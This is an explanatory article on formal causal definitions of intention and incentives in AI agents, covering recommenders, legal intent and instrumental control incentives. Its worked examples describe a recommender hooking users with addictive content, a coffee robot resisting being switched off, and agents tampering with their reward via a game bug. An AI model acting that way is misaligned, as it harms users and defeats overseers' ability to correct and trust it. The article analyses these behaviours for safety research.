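A spy has infiltrated an enemy navy and sends its submarines false information so that they sail into a minefield. Suppose the minefield lies to the east with probability 0.6 and to the west with probability 0.4. The spy's signal gets through with probability 0.9, and otherwise the submarines pick a direction at random. The spy gains 1 if they reach the minefield.

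Whether the spy intended the submarines to go east depends on the setting. In settings where his signal arrived, he intended them to go east if the minefield was to the east and west if it was to the west. In some other settings, the signal failed and the submarines entered the minefield anyway. The spy wanted this outcome, but Ward and colleagues do not count it as something he intentionally caused, because it would have happened whatever he had sent.

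Signalling towards the minefield is worth 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, and signalling away from it is worth 0.05. If the analyst guarantees the submarines' actual course in the settings where the signal arrives, signalling away also becomes worth 0.95. Extending the guarantee to the settings where the signal fails does not increase that value. The third informal version therefore applies the minimality condition to settings as well as outcomes. An outcome is intended in a setting only if the smallest set of guarantees that would make the alternative as good includes that outcome in that setting.

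### The full definition

To guarantee an outcome in some settings but not others, an analyst needs what Ward and colleagues call a contextual intervention. For a variable V and a chosen set of settings w, it works as follows:

- if the setting e is in w, then V = I(pa)
- if the setting e is not in w, then V = f(pa)

Here f is the normal equation for V, I is the equation the analyst replaces it with, and pa stands for the values of the variables with arrows into V. An ordinary intervention is the special case in which w contains every setting. The drawback of the extra precision is that V can now depend on all the background variables in the model instead of only its own, because whether f or I applies depends on the whole setting.

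Now suppose that the agent follows policy π. Let O be the variable or variables in question, e a setting, and REF(π) the reference set of other policies that the agent could have followed. The agent intentionally causes the values that O takes in e if there are a set of variables Y that includes O, a set of settings w(V) for each variable V in Y, and an alternative policy π̂ in REF(π) that meet three conditions:

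(1) e is in w(V) for every variable V in O;

(2) EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with each V in Y as under π in the settings w(V));

(3) no smaller choice of Y, or of any of the sets w(V), satisfies condition (2).

The left-hand side of condition (2) is the expected utility of the agent's actual policy. The right-hand side is the expected utility of the alternative policy π̂ when each variable in Y takes, in its own set of settings, the value that the actual policy would have given it, and everything else follows from π̂. Each variable has its own set of settings because an agent may care about one outcome in some circumstances and a different outcome in others. Policies here are deterministic, but an agent can still randomise if the model gives it a private background variable as a source of randomness.

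### A recommender and a sleeping user

Ward and colleagues illustrate the definition with a recommender system whose utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the recommender knows which. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The user watches anything that matches their preference and always watches addictive content.

Suppose the recommender always shows addictive content, which is worth 1, while showing everyone comedy is worth 0.5. If the analyst guarantees that a drama fan will watch anyway, showing everyone comedy is also worth 1, as much as the addictive content, so the recommender intentionally caused the drama fan to watch. Comparing the addictive content with showing everyone drama gives the same result for a comedy fan.

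This works only if the reference set leaves out the policy of matching the user's preference. That policy is also worth 1, so it already satisfies condition (2) when the analyst guarantees nothing, and condition (3) then rules out every larger set. If the reference set includes it, the recommender intended nothing by showing addictive content. This makes sense if intention is judged relative to an alternative. The recommender had a reason to prefer addictive content to showing everyone comedy, since more people would watch, but no reason to prefer it to giving people what they liked.

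Now suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with the app on, which earns the recommender a high reward whatever it shows. The paper doesn't specify the probability or the reward. In the table below, the user is asleep with probability 0.2, and each of the two preferences has probability 0.4. The reward is 3 when the user is asleep, because the app runs all night.

| Setting | Probability | Addictive content | Always comedy | Always comedy, with watching guaranteed for the drama fan |
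|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers comedy | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prefers drama | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Asleep | 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected utility | | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Guaranteeing the drama fan's viewing is enough to bring the alternative up to 1.4. Adding a guarantee for the sleeping user changes none of the numbers, so condition (3) removes it. This holds for any other alternative too, because a sleeping user leaves the app on under every policy. The recommender therefore intends awake users to watch but never intends the app to run for a sleeping user, even though it earns the most from sleeping users.

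### Two faults in the earlier definition

The earlier definition gets both cases wrong. We can treat "watches awake", "asleep with the app on" and "does not watch" as three possible values of one variable. The recommender intends to affect this variable, since guaranteeing its value throughout would make showing comedy as good as showing addictive content. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then pick the value with the highest expected utility among those that could occur, which is "asleep with the app on", worth 3.

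Their definition therefore counts an outcome as intended even though the recommender cannot influence it. The definition also fails to count the outcome that was the reason for showing addictive content, because an awake viewer is worth only 1. Ward and colleagues describe these as its two main problems.

The result depends partly on how the analyst describes the outcome. If the variable has only the values "app on" and "app off", the earlier definition correctly identifies "app on" as intended. But its conditions give the same result in every setting, so it cannot exclude the nights when the user is asleep.

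The second fault also occurs without a lucky windfall, as the spy example shows. Sending the submarines east in every setting would be worth 0.6 to the spy, and sending them west in every setting would be worth 0.4. Under the earlier definition, he intends only that they go east, although he deliberately sends them west whenever the minefield is in the west.

Considering the settings in which outcomes occur also removes the need to rank the outcomes. Suppose a doctor can operate on a patient who is sure to die without surgery, and the operation might cure the patient, give the patient ten more years or fail. If operating has no downside of its own, withholding surgery becomes as good as operating only when the analyst guarantees both the cures and the extra years. The doctor therefore intended each of them in the settings where it would occur. Where the operation fails, the patient dies with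 or without it, so the doctor did not intend the death.

### Why an intended outcome must be one that the decision caused

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. "Actual cause" is a technical term from Halpern's work on causation. The simplest test for a cause, whether the outcome would have happened without it, fails when there is a backup cause. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, and Billy would have thrown his own rock if she hadn't. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, even though Billy's would have shattered it otherwise.

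Halpern's definition therefore lets the analyst hold some other variables at their actual values. A decision is an actual cause of an outcome in a setting if both occur there and, with some such variables held fixed, a different decision would have led to a different outcome. A third condition, that the cause has no irrelevant parts, always holds when the cause is a single decision. If we hold fixed that Billy doesn't throw, the bottle would survive if Suzy didn't throw either, so her throw is an actual cause.

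The proof that a decision is an actual cause of the outcomes the agent intends uses minimality. Suppose that an agent intentionally causes an outcome in setting e. Then e belongs to a smallest set of settings in which the analyst has to guarantee that outcome. If the alternative policy already led to the same outcome in e, with the other guarantees in force, then guaranteeing it there would change nothing. The analyst could remove e, so the set would not have been a smallest one. The alternative must therefore lead to a different outcome in e while the other guaranteed variables hold their actual values, which makes the decision an actual cause.

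The paper then derives the stronger claim that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome in a setting where it would occur under every policy. The proof assumes that the analyst never needs to hold other variables fixed, which is false when there are backup causes. Suppose Suzy gains 10 if the bottle shatters, gains 10 if Billy does not throw, and loses 1 if she throws.

| What the analyst guarantees | Suzy throws | Suzy does not throw |
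|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 | 10 |
| The bottle shatters | 19 | 10 |
| Billy does not throw | 19 | 10 |
| Both | 19 | 20 |

Not throwing is as good as throwing only when both guarantees are in place, so the two form a minimal set. By the definition, Suzy intentionally caused the bottle to shatter, even though it would have shattered whatever she did. Her throw is still an actual cause of the shattering, so the example is consistent with the theorem but contradicts the stronger claim. The conclusion about the sleeping user doesn't change, because no guarantee in that example affects whether the user is asleep.

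### The agent's beliefs

The test uses the agent's own model, and using the true model instead can reverse the verdict. Louis accidentally ran over a pedestrian without knowing that it was the uncle he was on his way to kill. Ward and colleagues use two graphs to conclude that he did not intend the death. In Louis's model, the pedestrian's death and the uncle's death are separate variables, and only the uncle's death affects his utility. In the true model, they are the same variable, so an analyst who ran the test on it would find that hitting the pedestrian gave Louis what he wanted and wrongly conclude that he intended the death.

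False beliefs can also create intentions. If the recommender wrongly believed that addictive content sends people to sleep, then in its own model it could influence whether they slept, and it could show addictive content for that purpose.

An agent can intend an unlikely outcome. Ashton describes a plane owner whose bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off. Suppose the insurance payout is worth 100 to the owner and an afternoon's shopping is worth 1, ignoring any value the owner places on the passengers' lives. Planting the bomb is then worth 1.5, so the owner prefers it to shopping. If the analyst guarantees the payout in the settings where the bomb would explode, shopping is worth 2.5 and planting the bomb is still worth 1.5, so the owner would go shopping instead. The owner therefore intended to collect the insurance by planting the bomb.

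Ashton sets out seven requirements for a definition of intent that could apply to algorithms. One is that an agent can intend an outcome it is unlikely to achieve. Without this requirement, the law would excuse any crime that was unlikely to succeed. Ward and colleagues argue that their definition meets every requirement except the one about side effects, which they deliberately leave out because they want to capture only the outcomes the agent acted to bring about.

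The definition is hard to apply to many reinforcement learning agents because it depends on the agent's beliefs. A "model-free" agent learns which actions tend to earn reward without learning a model of how its environment works. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) asks whether such an agent can have intentions in the legal sense. It uses Duff's account, on which a person who intends an outcome wants it, believes that the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The reward can plausibly count as the want. Training also reinforces actions that tend to produce the rewarded outcome, which looks a little like acting on a belief. But the paper concedes that this may stretch "belief" too far, since an agent without a model does not know what its action could lead to. Ward and colleagues avoid this problem with a companion definition that relies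 on changes in behaviour instead of the agent's model.

### Means to an end

The definition counts both means and ends as intended. In another example from Ward and colleagues, a robot fetching coffee has to acquire beans, operate an espresso machine and resist any attempt to switch it off before the coffee is ready. Say that the coffee is worth 10 and each of the three steps subtracts 1, so the whole plan is worth 7.

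If the analyst guarantees the beans, a policy that skips only the trip to get them is worth 8, so the robot intended to acquire the beans. The same calculation applies to the espresso machine and to staying switched on. The robot resists being switched off because it cannot make coffee while off, even if it does not value staying on for its own sake.

This verdict is less sensitive than most to changes in the reference set. If the only alternative is to do nothing, guaranteeing one or two of the steps doesn't produce the coffee, because the robot never carries out the rest. Guaranteeing all three does, so they form a minimal set and each still counts as intended.

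### Where minimality still gives the wrong answer

The example of the student who valued both her grades and the job they would bring remains a problem. Guaranteeing the grades still brings the job, so the grades alone are enough and the minimal set leaves out the job. Choosing the settings more carefully cannot help, because the example has only one setting. The analyst still has to add a separate variable for the student's satisfaction with her grades.

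Applying minimality to settings creates a similar problem when the action itself reduces the agent's utility. In the garage fire, the probability that Alice's car is near the garage and the insurer honours the claim is 0.72, and the probability that the car is away and the insurer honours the claim is 0.08. Suppose the trouble of setting the fire reduces Bob's expected utility from burning the garage by 0.1, from 0.8 to 0.7.

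If the analyst guarantees the payment only when the car is near, leaving the garage alone is worth 0.72, which is enough. The payment when the car is away is worth only 0.08, which is too little by itself and unnecessary once the other payment is guaranteed. The definition therefore implies that Bob intentionally caused the insurer to pay when Alice's car was near the garage but not when it was somewhere else, even though the car has nothing to do with why he wanted the money.

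The earlier test for intending to affect a variable avoids this problem because it guarantees the payment in every setting at once. An analyst can also avoid it by leaving the car's position out of the model, which merges the two settings into one with probability 0.8. But the analyst then has to know beforehand that the car's position is irrelevant, and with an unfamiliar agent this may be part of what the analyst is using the test to find out. The analyst could instead use the settings only to check whether the agent's choice made a difference, and ignore how the minimality condition divides the settings where it did.

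### One decision at a time

Ward and colleagues restrict the definition to models with a single decision, but choosing a whole policy for a reinforcement learning problem can count as one decision. They see this as an advantage because someone who settles on a policy has committed to the later actions it prescribes, and commitment is another of Ashton's requirements.

The definition identifies the reasons for a policy as a whole. A model with one decision cannot represent a robot changing its aim halfway through delivering a box. Such a model also treats any other agents as part of the environment. The paper leaves models with several decisions to future work.

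### Later alternatives and criticisms

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines deception by its effects instead of by intention. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs that change the receiver's behavior in ways that benefit the sender. Researchers can therefore identify deception without attributing mental states to a model, but the survey still treats intention as essential where a system's goals are openly adversarial or its reasoning suggests strategic manipulation.

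If a system sends a message for a reason other than to mislead, but the message misleads people in the system's favour as a by-product, the survey's definition can count this as deception. Under the guarantee test, the system would not have intended to mislead them.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, calls consensus on a formal definition of intention an open problem and recalls that the people who wrote a standard textbook on multi-agent systems described the attempt as "the road to hell". It says the 2024 definition models intentions as instrumental goals. That description fits the coffee robot's beans, but the definition also covers Alice's wish to help people, which is not instrumental because she has it for its own sake.

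*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It criticises a different measure, which scores how well a goal predicts an agent's decisions, but that measure uses the same kind of causal diagram. The paper argues that when a mouse runs through a maze towards some cheese, what it means for the mouse to intend to eat the cheese is "up for negotiation". Part of this applies to subjective intention too. Whether the student's job counts as intended depends on whether the analyst gives her satisfaction its own variable, and the definition does not determine which model is right.

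Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring an AI system's behaviour instead of asking a counterfactual question. The system gets a score from 0 to 4 on each of five features: purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence. The average places it on one of five levels, and they recommend closer human oversight at higher levels. They estimate that a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision would score about 3.0, the second-highest level.

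The scheme is still an unvalidated proposal. A high score indicates that a system pursues goals in an organised way, but not which outcomes it pursues. Courier and Breaker, the two robots that break the same vase for different reasons, could easily get the same score.

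## Side effects that were foreseen or cannot be separated from the means

Some harms are hard to classify as intended or accidental. A harm may be so closely tied to the agent's means that it is unclear whether the agent intended it too. Or the agent may foresee the harm, prefer to avoid it, and act anyway.

### The loop trolley case

In the loop version of the trolley problem, the side track with one man on it rejoins the main track ahead of the five people. The trolley would still reach them if hitting the man did not stop it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that people typically find throwing the switch less acceptable in this version.

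Their model has separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies, and whether the trolley stops in time. The hit causes both the death and the stop. A simpler model merges the hit and the death into one variable, so that the death stops the trolley. Suppose saving the five is worth 5 to the agent and the man's death is worth −1.

| What the analyst guarantees | Throw the switch | Do nothing (hit and death separate) | Do nothing (hit and death merged) |
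|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The trolley hits the man | 4 | 4 | not in the model |
| The man dies | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| The trolley stops | 4 | 5 | 5 |

If the hit and the man's death are separate variables, guaranteeing the hit makes doing nothing as good as throwing the switch, so the agent intended to hit him. Guaranteeing his death only makes doing nothing worse, and adding his death to another guarantee is unnecessary, so on this model the agent did not intend to kill him. If a single variable covers both the hit and the death, guaranteeing his death saves the five, so the agent did intend it. The agent's values and the events on the track are the same in both models.

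Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the merged model suits an agent who "cannot even imagine hitting the person without killing him", and they accept that intention depends on the choice of variables. The difficulty arises only when the death is tied to a means. If the man on an ordinary side track were about to blow up ten other people, his death would be valuable in itself, and the test would count it as intended along with the rescue of the five.

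### The closeness problem

The choice of variables matters morally if one accepts the doctrine of double effect. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's summary, the doctrine permits an action with good and bad effects if the agent intends the good ones, does not intend the bad ones either as ends or as means, and the good outweighs the bad. An agent could satisfy the doctrine too easily by describing its means narrowly.

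Philippa Foot raised this problem in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, water is rising behind him, and the people trapped inside have a stick of dynamite. They could claim that they intend only to blow him to pieces and merely foresee his death. Foot thought that defenders of the doctrine would be right to reject this excuse, but would have trouble explaining how close an effect must be to the aim before it counts as part of the aim.

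Jonathan Bennett made the problem harder in *Morality and Consequences* (1981). He pointed out that a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, needs them only to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. If they came back to life after the war, the plan would still have worked. Yet the terror bomber seems to intend the deaths, while a strategic bomber only foresees such deaths.

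Bennett's argument changes the causal graph. If the bombs cause deaths and the deaths lower morale, guaranteeing the deaths would remove the terror bomber's reason to bomb, so he intended them. But suppose the bombs leave the bodies motionless, which lowers morale and, on a separate branch, means that the civilians never wake up. Guaranteeing that they never wake up would then do nothing for morale unless it also made them motionless now, so their deaths no longer count as intended. The deaths caused by the strategic bomber are on a side branch in either case.

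One reply is to accept the narrow description, as John Finnis, Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle did in *"Direct" and "Indirect"* (2001). They argued that people intend only what their plans strictly include. This suggests that a modeller should separate everything that can be separated. However, there may be no finest level of description to stop at. An analyst could split "the trolley hits the man" into "something heavy is in the trolley's way" and "the heavy thing is a man", and conclude that the agent did not even intend to hit a man.

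William FitzPatrick's reply, in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* (2006), distinguishes harms that a means causes from harms that it constitutes. Blowing a man to pieces constitutes killing him, so nobody can intend one without the other. This fits causal modelling well, because it makes no sense to intervene on one variable while holding another fixed if the two cannot vary independently. An analyst should therefore merge "blown to pieces" and "dead" into one variable. But a person can survive being hit by a trolley, so under this rule the variables in the loop case stay separate and the death counts as unintended.

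In *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), Warren Quinn asked whether the agent deliberately involved the victims in something because involving them would serve its purpose, rather than whether it intended the harm itself. The terror bomber and the agent in the loop case both involve their victims in this way, but the strategic bomber does not. The agent in the loop case intends either to hit the man or to kill him, depending on the model, and the moral verdict is the same under both models. I think that makes Quinn's reply the most useful of these for an analyst.

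However, none of these replies gives a complete rule for choosing variables. Quinn's makes the choice matter less, and FitzPatrick's settles only the cases where the harm cannot be separated from the means.

### Direct and oblique intent

Robot D raises a different problem. It takes the short route even though it loses a point for breaking the vase. The breakage is clearly on a side branch, but D knows it will happen. Criminal law has a category for outcomes that a person foresees but does not aim at.

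A person *directly* intends a result if they act in order to bring it about, whether as an end or as a means. In a 1960 English case that Ashton describes, a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption, and the court held that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. A person *obliquely* intends a side effect that they know is almost certain. For example, a patient who has a tooth pulled to prevent future toothache obliquely intends the pain of the extraction.

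The standard example comes from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. Someone plants a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. The bomber does not want to kill the passengers but knows that they will almost certainly die if it explodes. The payout is again worth 100 and an afternoon's shopping 1, and Ashton does not specify how much the deaths reduce the plan's value to the bomber. If they reduce it by 20 and the bomb is reliable, planting it is worth 80. Shopping would be worth 101 if the payout were guaranteed, and 81 if the explosion were guaranteed, since that brings both the payout and the deaths. Both values exceed 80, so the bomber intended the payout and the explosion. If only the deaths were guaranteed, shopping would be worth −19, which is less than 80, so the bomber can truthfully deny having aimed at them.

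That denial is not a defence to murder. Under the jury direction from *R v Woollin*, English jurors may find the necessary intention only if they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant realised this. It is not enough that a reasonable person would have realised it. English courts briefly used that standard after a 1961 case, but it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

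Read literally, the direction would acquit a bomber whose bomb was unlikely to explode. A Law Commission draft avoids this by basing intent on what the defendant knew would happen if the plan succeeded. J. C. Smith, a legal scholar whom Ashton cites, wanted a further exception for people who act to prevent the result in question.

### Four grades of culpability

The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many US states have adopted in part, sorts a person's state of mind into four levels. The code applies to people, so the robots in this table are illustrations.

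| Grade | What it requires | A robot in a similar position |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A conscious aim of causing the result | Breaker, which picks its route in order to break the vase |
| Knowledge | Awareness that the result is practically certain | D, which expects the vase to break and would rather it didn't |
| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A robot that expects a one-in-three chance of breakage and does not slow down |
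| Negligence | Failure to foresee what a reasonable person would have foreseen | A robot with no representation of vases, working in a room full of them |

Oblique intent corresponds roughly to knowledge. Ashton expects it to matter more than purpose for algorithms, because they seem more likely to do harm by pursuing a goal carelessly than by aiming at harm.

Recklessness is harder to program against, because the designer needs an outside standard for which risks are acceptable. A single threshold won't work, since a 0.5% chance of killing someone is much worse than a 0.5% chance of breaking a window. Repetition also matters, because a robot that runs a 0.5% risk on each of 1,000 independent trips has a 99.3% chance of causing the harm at least once.

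### Ashton's requirements for a definition of intent

Ashton's preprint lists twelve requirements for a legal definition of intent that could apply to algorithms. Ward and colleagues assess their own definition of subjective intention against seven of them.

| Requirement | Ward and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|
| The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result | Meets it: the decision must be an actual cause in the agent's own model |
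| The result need not be likely | Meets it: any probability above zero is enough |
| The agent's own view determines what is foreseeable and what causes what | Meets it: the test uses the agent's model |
| Intent does not depend on success | Meets it: the test uses beliefs, not what actually happened |
| Necessary means to an intended end are also intended | Meets it: the test covers instrumental goals |
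| Almost certain side effects can be obliquely intended | Does not meet it: the definition covers direct intent only |
| Intending future results requires commitment to future actions | Meets it: the test applies to a whole policy |

The entry on success needs qualifying because the definition identifies what an agent intentionally causes in each setting. If the aircraft bomb is a dud, the bomber did not intentionally cause a payout in the actual setting, but did intend one in the settings where the bomb would have exploded. A court trying the bomber for attempted fraud would have to consider those settings.

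### A formal definition of oblique intent

Ashton fills the gap on side effects with a definition based on probabilities. Suppose an agent does a and intends an outcome o. Let x be an outcome of some other variable, and let C be a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The agent obliquely intends x if either of these conditions holds:

(a) P(x, if the agent does a) > C

(b) P(x, if the agent does a and o occurs) > C

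The probabilities are the ones the agent assigns. Condition (b) covers the case of the unreliable bomb. If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers have only a 1.5% chance of dying, so condition (a) fails. But the insurer pays only if the plane explodes, and in that case the passengers die, so condition (b) holds for any threshold.

Neither condition refers to utility, so an analyst does not need to know how the agent values the side effect. Agent D, which loses a point when the vase breaks, and agent A, which is indifferent, both obliquely intend the breakage. Condition (a) requires only that the agent intended some outcome, but condition (b) requires the analyst to know which outcome, and identifying it with the guarantee test still takes a utility function.

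Whether a side effect counts as obliquely intended can depend on the threshold. When Bob burns down his garage, the probability that Alice's car is close enough to be destroyed is 0.9, whether or not the insurer pays. Bob obliquely intends to destroy the car if the threshold is 0.85 but not if it is 0.95, in which case a prosecutor would have to argue recklessness. Ashton does not fix the threshold, C, though "virtual certainty" suggests a high value.

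The formal version also omits a requirement in Ashton's verbal definition, that the action or the intended outcome must *cause* the side effect. Conditions (a) and (b) require only that the side effect be likely. As written, they imply that the aircraft bomber obliquely intends the sun to rise the next morning, so an analyst has to add the causal requirement back.

Oblique intent makes the choice of variables in the loop case less important. The agent obliquely intends the death if the model uses separate variables for the hit and the death, and directly intends it if the model combines them into one. However, the agent also obliquely intends the man's death on the ordinary side track, so the definition cannot explain why people judge the two cases differently. Ashton accepts that some excuses must come from outside a theory of intent, such as the doctrine of double effect for surgeons or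 the legal defence of necessity.

### Finding side effects in a causal graph

AI researchers have left the term "side effect" vague, according to Ashton (2022), in *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs*. Ashton starts instead from medicine, where a side effect is a reaction secondary to the intended effect of a treatment. On that view, nobody can identify an algorithm's side effects before identifying what it intended. The procedure is as follows:

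1. Identify every outcome that the policy was intended to bring about.
2. Add every intermediate outcome that was necessary for those outcomes.
3. Count whatever else depends causally on the policy as a side effect.

A side effect may not occur even when the intended outcome does. An intended outcome that fails is not a side effect, and Ashton tentatively calls it an "adverse outcome".

In the garage fire, the insurance payment is the intended outcome and the fire is a necessary step towards it. The damage to Alice's car is neither, so the procedure classes it as a side effect. For Breaker, the broken vase is an intended outcome, so the procedure excludes it at the first step, although it was never part of the designer's task. The procedure therefore finds incidental effects but can miss the side effects that a designer would most want to know about.

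The second step, which Ashton calls the "omelette requirement", brings back the closeness problem. In the loop case, whether the man's death counts as a side effect depends on what the analyst means by "necessary". His death is necessary if that means the trolley never stops without him dying, but not if it means the trolley would not have stopped had he somehow survived the hit.

### Incidental does not mean excused

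Ashton warns that calling a harm a side effect tacitly lowers responsibility for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own measure of blame shows that it need not. Their degree of blameworthiness for an outcome, compared with an alternative action a′, is

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the outcome is under a than under a′ (or 0 if it is no more likely), c is the cost of an action, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger N is, the less a costly alternative reduces the agent's blameworthiness. For D, the short route makes breakage certain and the long route rules it out, so δ is 1. The short route costs 4 points and the long route costs 6. If N is 10, D's blameworthiness compared with taking the long route is (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8. Compared with staying put, which costs nothing, it is 1. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest of these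 values, which is 1.

The formula does not include intention, so Robot B, which took the same route to break the vase, gets the same scores as D. The analyst also does not have to use the agent's own probabilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings about patients with heart conditions. They would judge the doctor by the probabilities the doctor would have had after reading the warnings.

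### Whether the law should look for intent in AI systems

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the law should not look for intentions in AI programs themselves, but should treat a program as if it had intended whatever results were reasonably foreseeable. They would hold the people who build and use the programs to objective standards such as reasonable care. They argue that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depended on intent, people could escape it by using a program to do what they would otherwise have done themselves.

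Ayres and Balkin also argue that the usual reason for examining a defendant's actual state of mind does not apply to AI programs. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a person accused of making online threats had at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would find the messages threatening. The Court wanted to avoid deterring lawful speech, but an AI program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear of prosecution. If a language model invents a list of crimes that someone never committed, Ayres and Balkin would compare its designer to the maker of a defective product rather than ask whether the model acted with malice.

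Objective standards still leave room for argument about what was foreseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, predicts that developers will claim they could not have foreseen a harm because it arose in a novel or obscure way. It argues that accepting this defence would misplace responsibility.

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts have long inferred intent, attributed it and even treated it as a fiction to allocate blame and manage risk. Legal intent, they argue, has never been a simple report of someone's inner mental state. On this view, a court can discuss an AI system's intent without deciding whether the system has a mind. The causal tests don't require a mind either, so Ayres and Balkin's premise that AI lacks human intentions does not count against the tests. Ayres and Balkin's argument about liberty is stronger, because it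 would hold even if the tests worked perfectly.

Ashton gives two reasons for wanting a test anyway. The first is that owners would find it harder to deny knowing what their algorithm was trying to do if a recognised test could show it. The second is that some offences depend on the reason for an act. "Spoofing" in financial markets, for example, means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. A legitimate trading algorithm also cancels orders, and its owner can foresee that it will. A presumption that algorithms intend whatever is foreseeable would treat spoofing and legitimate trading alike, so a regulator would still need to find out why the algorithm placed the orders.

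## Incentives to influence an outcome and how to remove them

The guarantee test requires a policy, so it cannot be used before training. But a designer usually knows beforehand what the reward depends on and roughly how the agent's actions will affect the world. The designer can use this to work out whether an agent that maximised the reward could gain by influencing a given variable, and can sometimes redesign the reward to remove that incentive.

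An early attempt, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), asked whether the agent would earn more if it could set the variable however it liked. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that this counts too much. A chess program would always do better if its opponent resigned at once, but no move it can make brings that about. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, therefore consider only the influence that the agent can have through its own decision. They say that there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π\*, there is some alternative decision d for which

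EU(π\*) ≠ EU(π\*, with X as under d)

Both sides are expected utilities given what the agent observes when it decides. On the right-hand side the agent still follows π\*, but X takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen d. Any difference between the two sides is the part of the decision's effect on utility that passes through X.

In the garage fire, burning the garage is worth 0.8 to Bob. If he burns it but the insurer responds as though he had left it alone, he gets 0, so he has an instrumental control incentive on the payment. If he burns it but what happens to Alice's car is the same as if he had left the garage alone, he still gets 0.8, so he has no such incentive on the car. The guarantee test instead keeps the outcome as it was under the actual policy and varies the decision.

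### Reading incentives from the graph

A designer can often rule out an incentive from the causal graph alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility variable. "Admits" means that some choice of equations for the graph would produce the incentive.

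The "only if" half can be proved in two cases. If no path runs from the decision to X, then X has the same value under every decision, so replacing it with its value under d changes nothing. If no path runs from X to the utility, the replacement may change X but not the utility. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal. For the "if" half, the paper shows how to construct suitable equations for any graph that has a path from the decision through X to the utility.

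Ward and colleagues prove that the same criterion applies to intention. Under their soundness theorem, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the graph has a directed path from the decision through that outcome's variable to a utility. Without the path, a guarantee on the variable would not affect the comparison between policies, so the minimality condition would exclude the variable. Under their completeness theorem, for every graph with such a path, there are equations, probabilities, a policy and a setting for which the agent intentionally causes the outcome. They prove this by making the utility depend only on that outcome, and the outcome only on the decision.

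So if no path to the reward runs through an outcome, the agent cannot intend that outcome, however capable it is. A path shows only that intention is possible, because an arrow may have little or no weight in the equations. For example, the same graph could describe all four vase-breaking robots, with paths to the reward through both the goal and the vase, although only B and C intended to break the vase.

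The conclusion also depends on the graph being accurate. An agent that wrongly believes in a path missing from the designer's graph could still act on it. Everitt and colleagues add that a graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and that causal diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. Designers do have an advantage over other users of causal models because they choose the objective themselves and so already know many of the arrows.

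### How an incentive differs from an intention

An instrumental control incentive concerns what optimal policies gain or lose through their effect on a variable, while intention concerns why the agent chose its policy. The two share a graphical criterion, but either can occur without the other.

Robot D, which loses 1 point for a broken vase, has an incentive to control the vase but does not intend to break it. Its best policy is to take the short route and break the vase, which earns 5 points. If it took the short route and the vase stayed whole, as it would on the long route, D would earn 6. Because these values differ, D has an instrumental control incentive on the vase. The definition counts any difference, whether a loss or a gain. Here breaking the vase lowers D's reward, so it is not D's reason for taking the short route.

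An agent can also intend an outcome without having an instrumental control incentive over it, but this requires two optimal policies. In Ward and colleagues' example, a recommender can get every user to watch either by matching their tastes or by showing addictive content. Suppose the model has an extra variable for whether the user is hooked. A recommender that matches tastes gains nothing from hooking anyone, since its users watch anyway. An instrumental control incentive exists only if every optimal policy makes use of the variable, so there is none here. A recommender that shows addictive content still intends to hook drama fans, relative to the alternative of showing everyone comedy.

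Training can also fail to produce an optimal policy. For example, the CoinRun agent ran past the coin even though it had an incentive to collect it. Incentive analysis is most predictive for agents capable enough to find the behaviour that earns the most reward.

### Reward tampering

The clearest case of an unwanted instrumental goal is interfering with the reward itself. In practice, a program computes an agent's reward from sensor data, and a user often corrects the program. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter et al., 2021) studies agents that could interfere with this process. For example, some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use this bug to set its own score.

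Their main example is a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. At each step the reward is

θ₁ × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ₂ × (rocks in the goal area)

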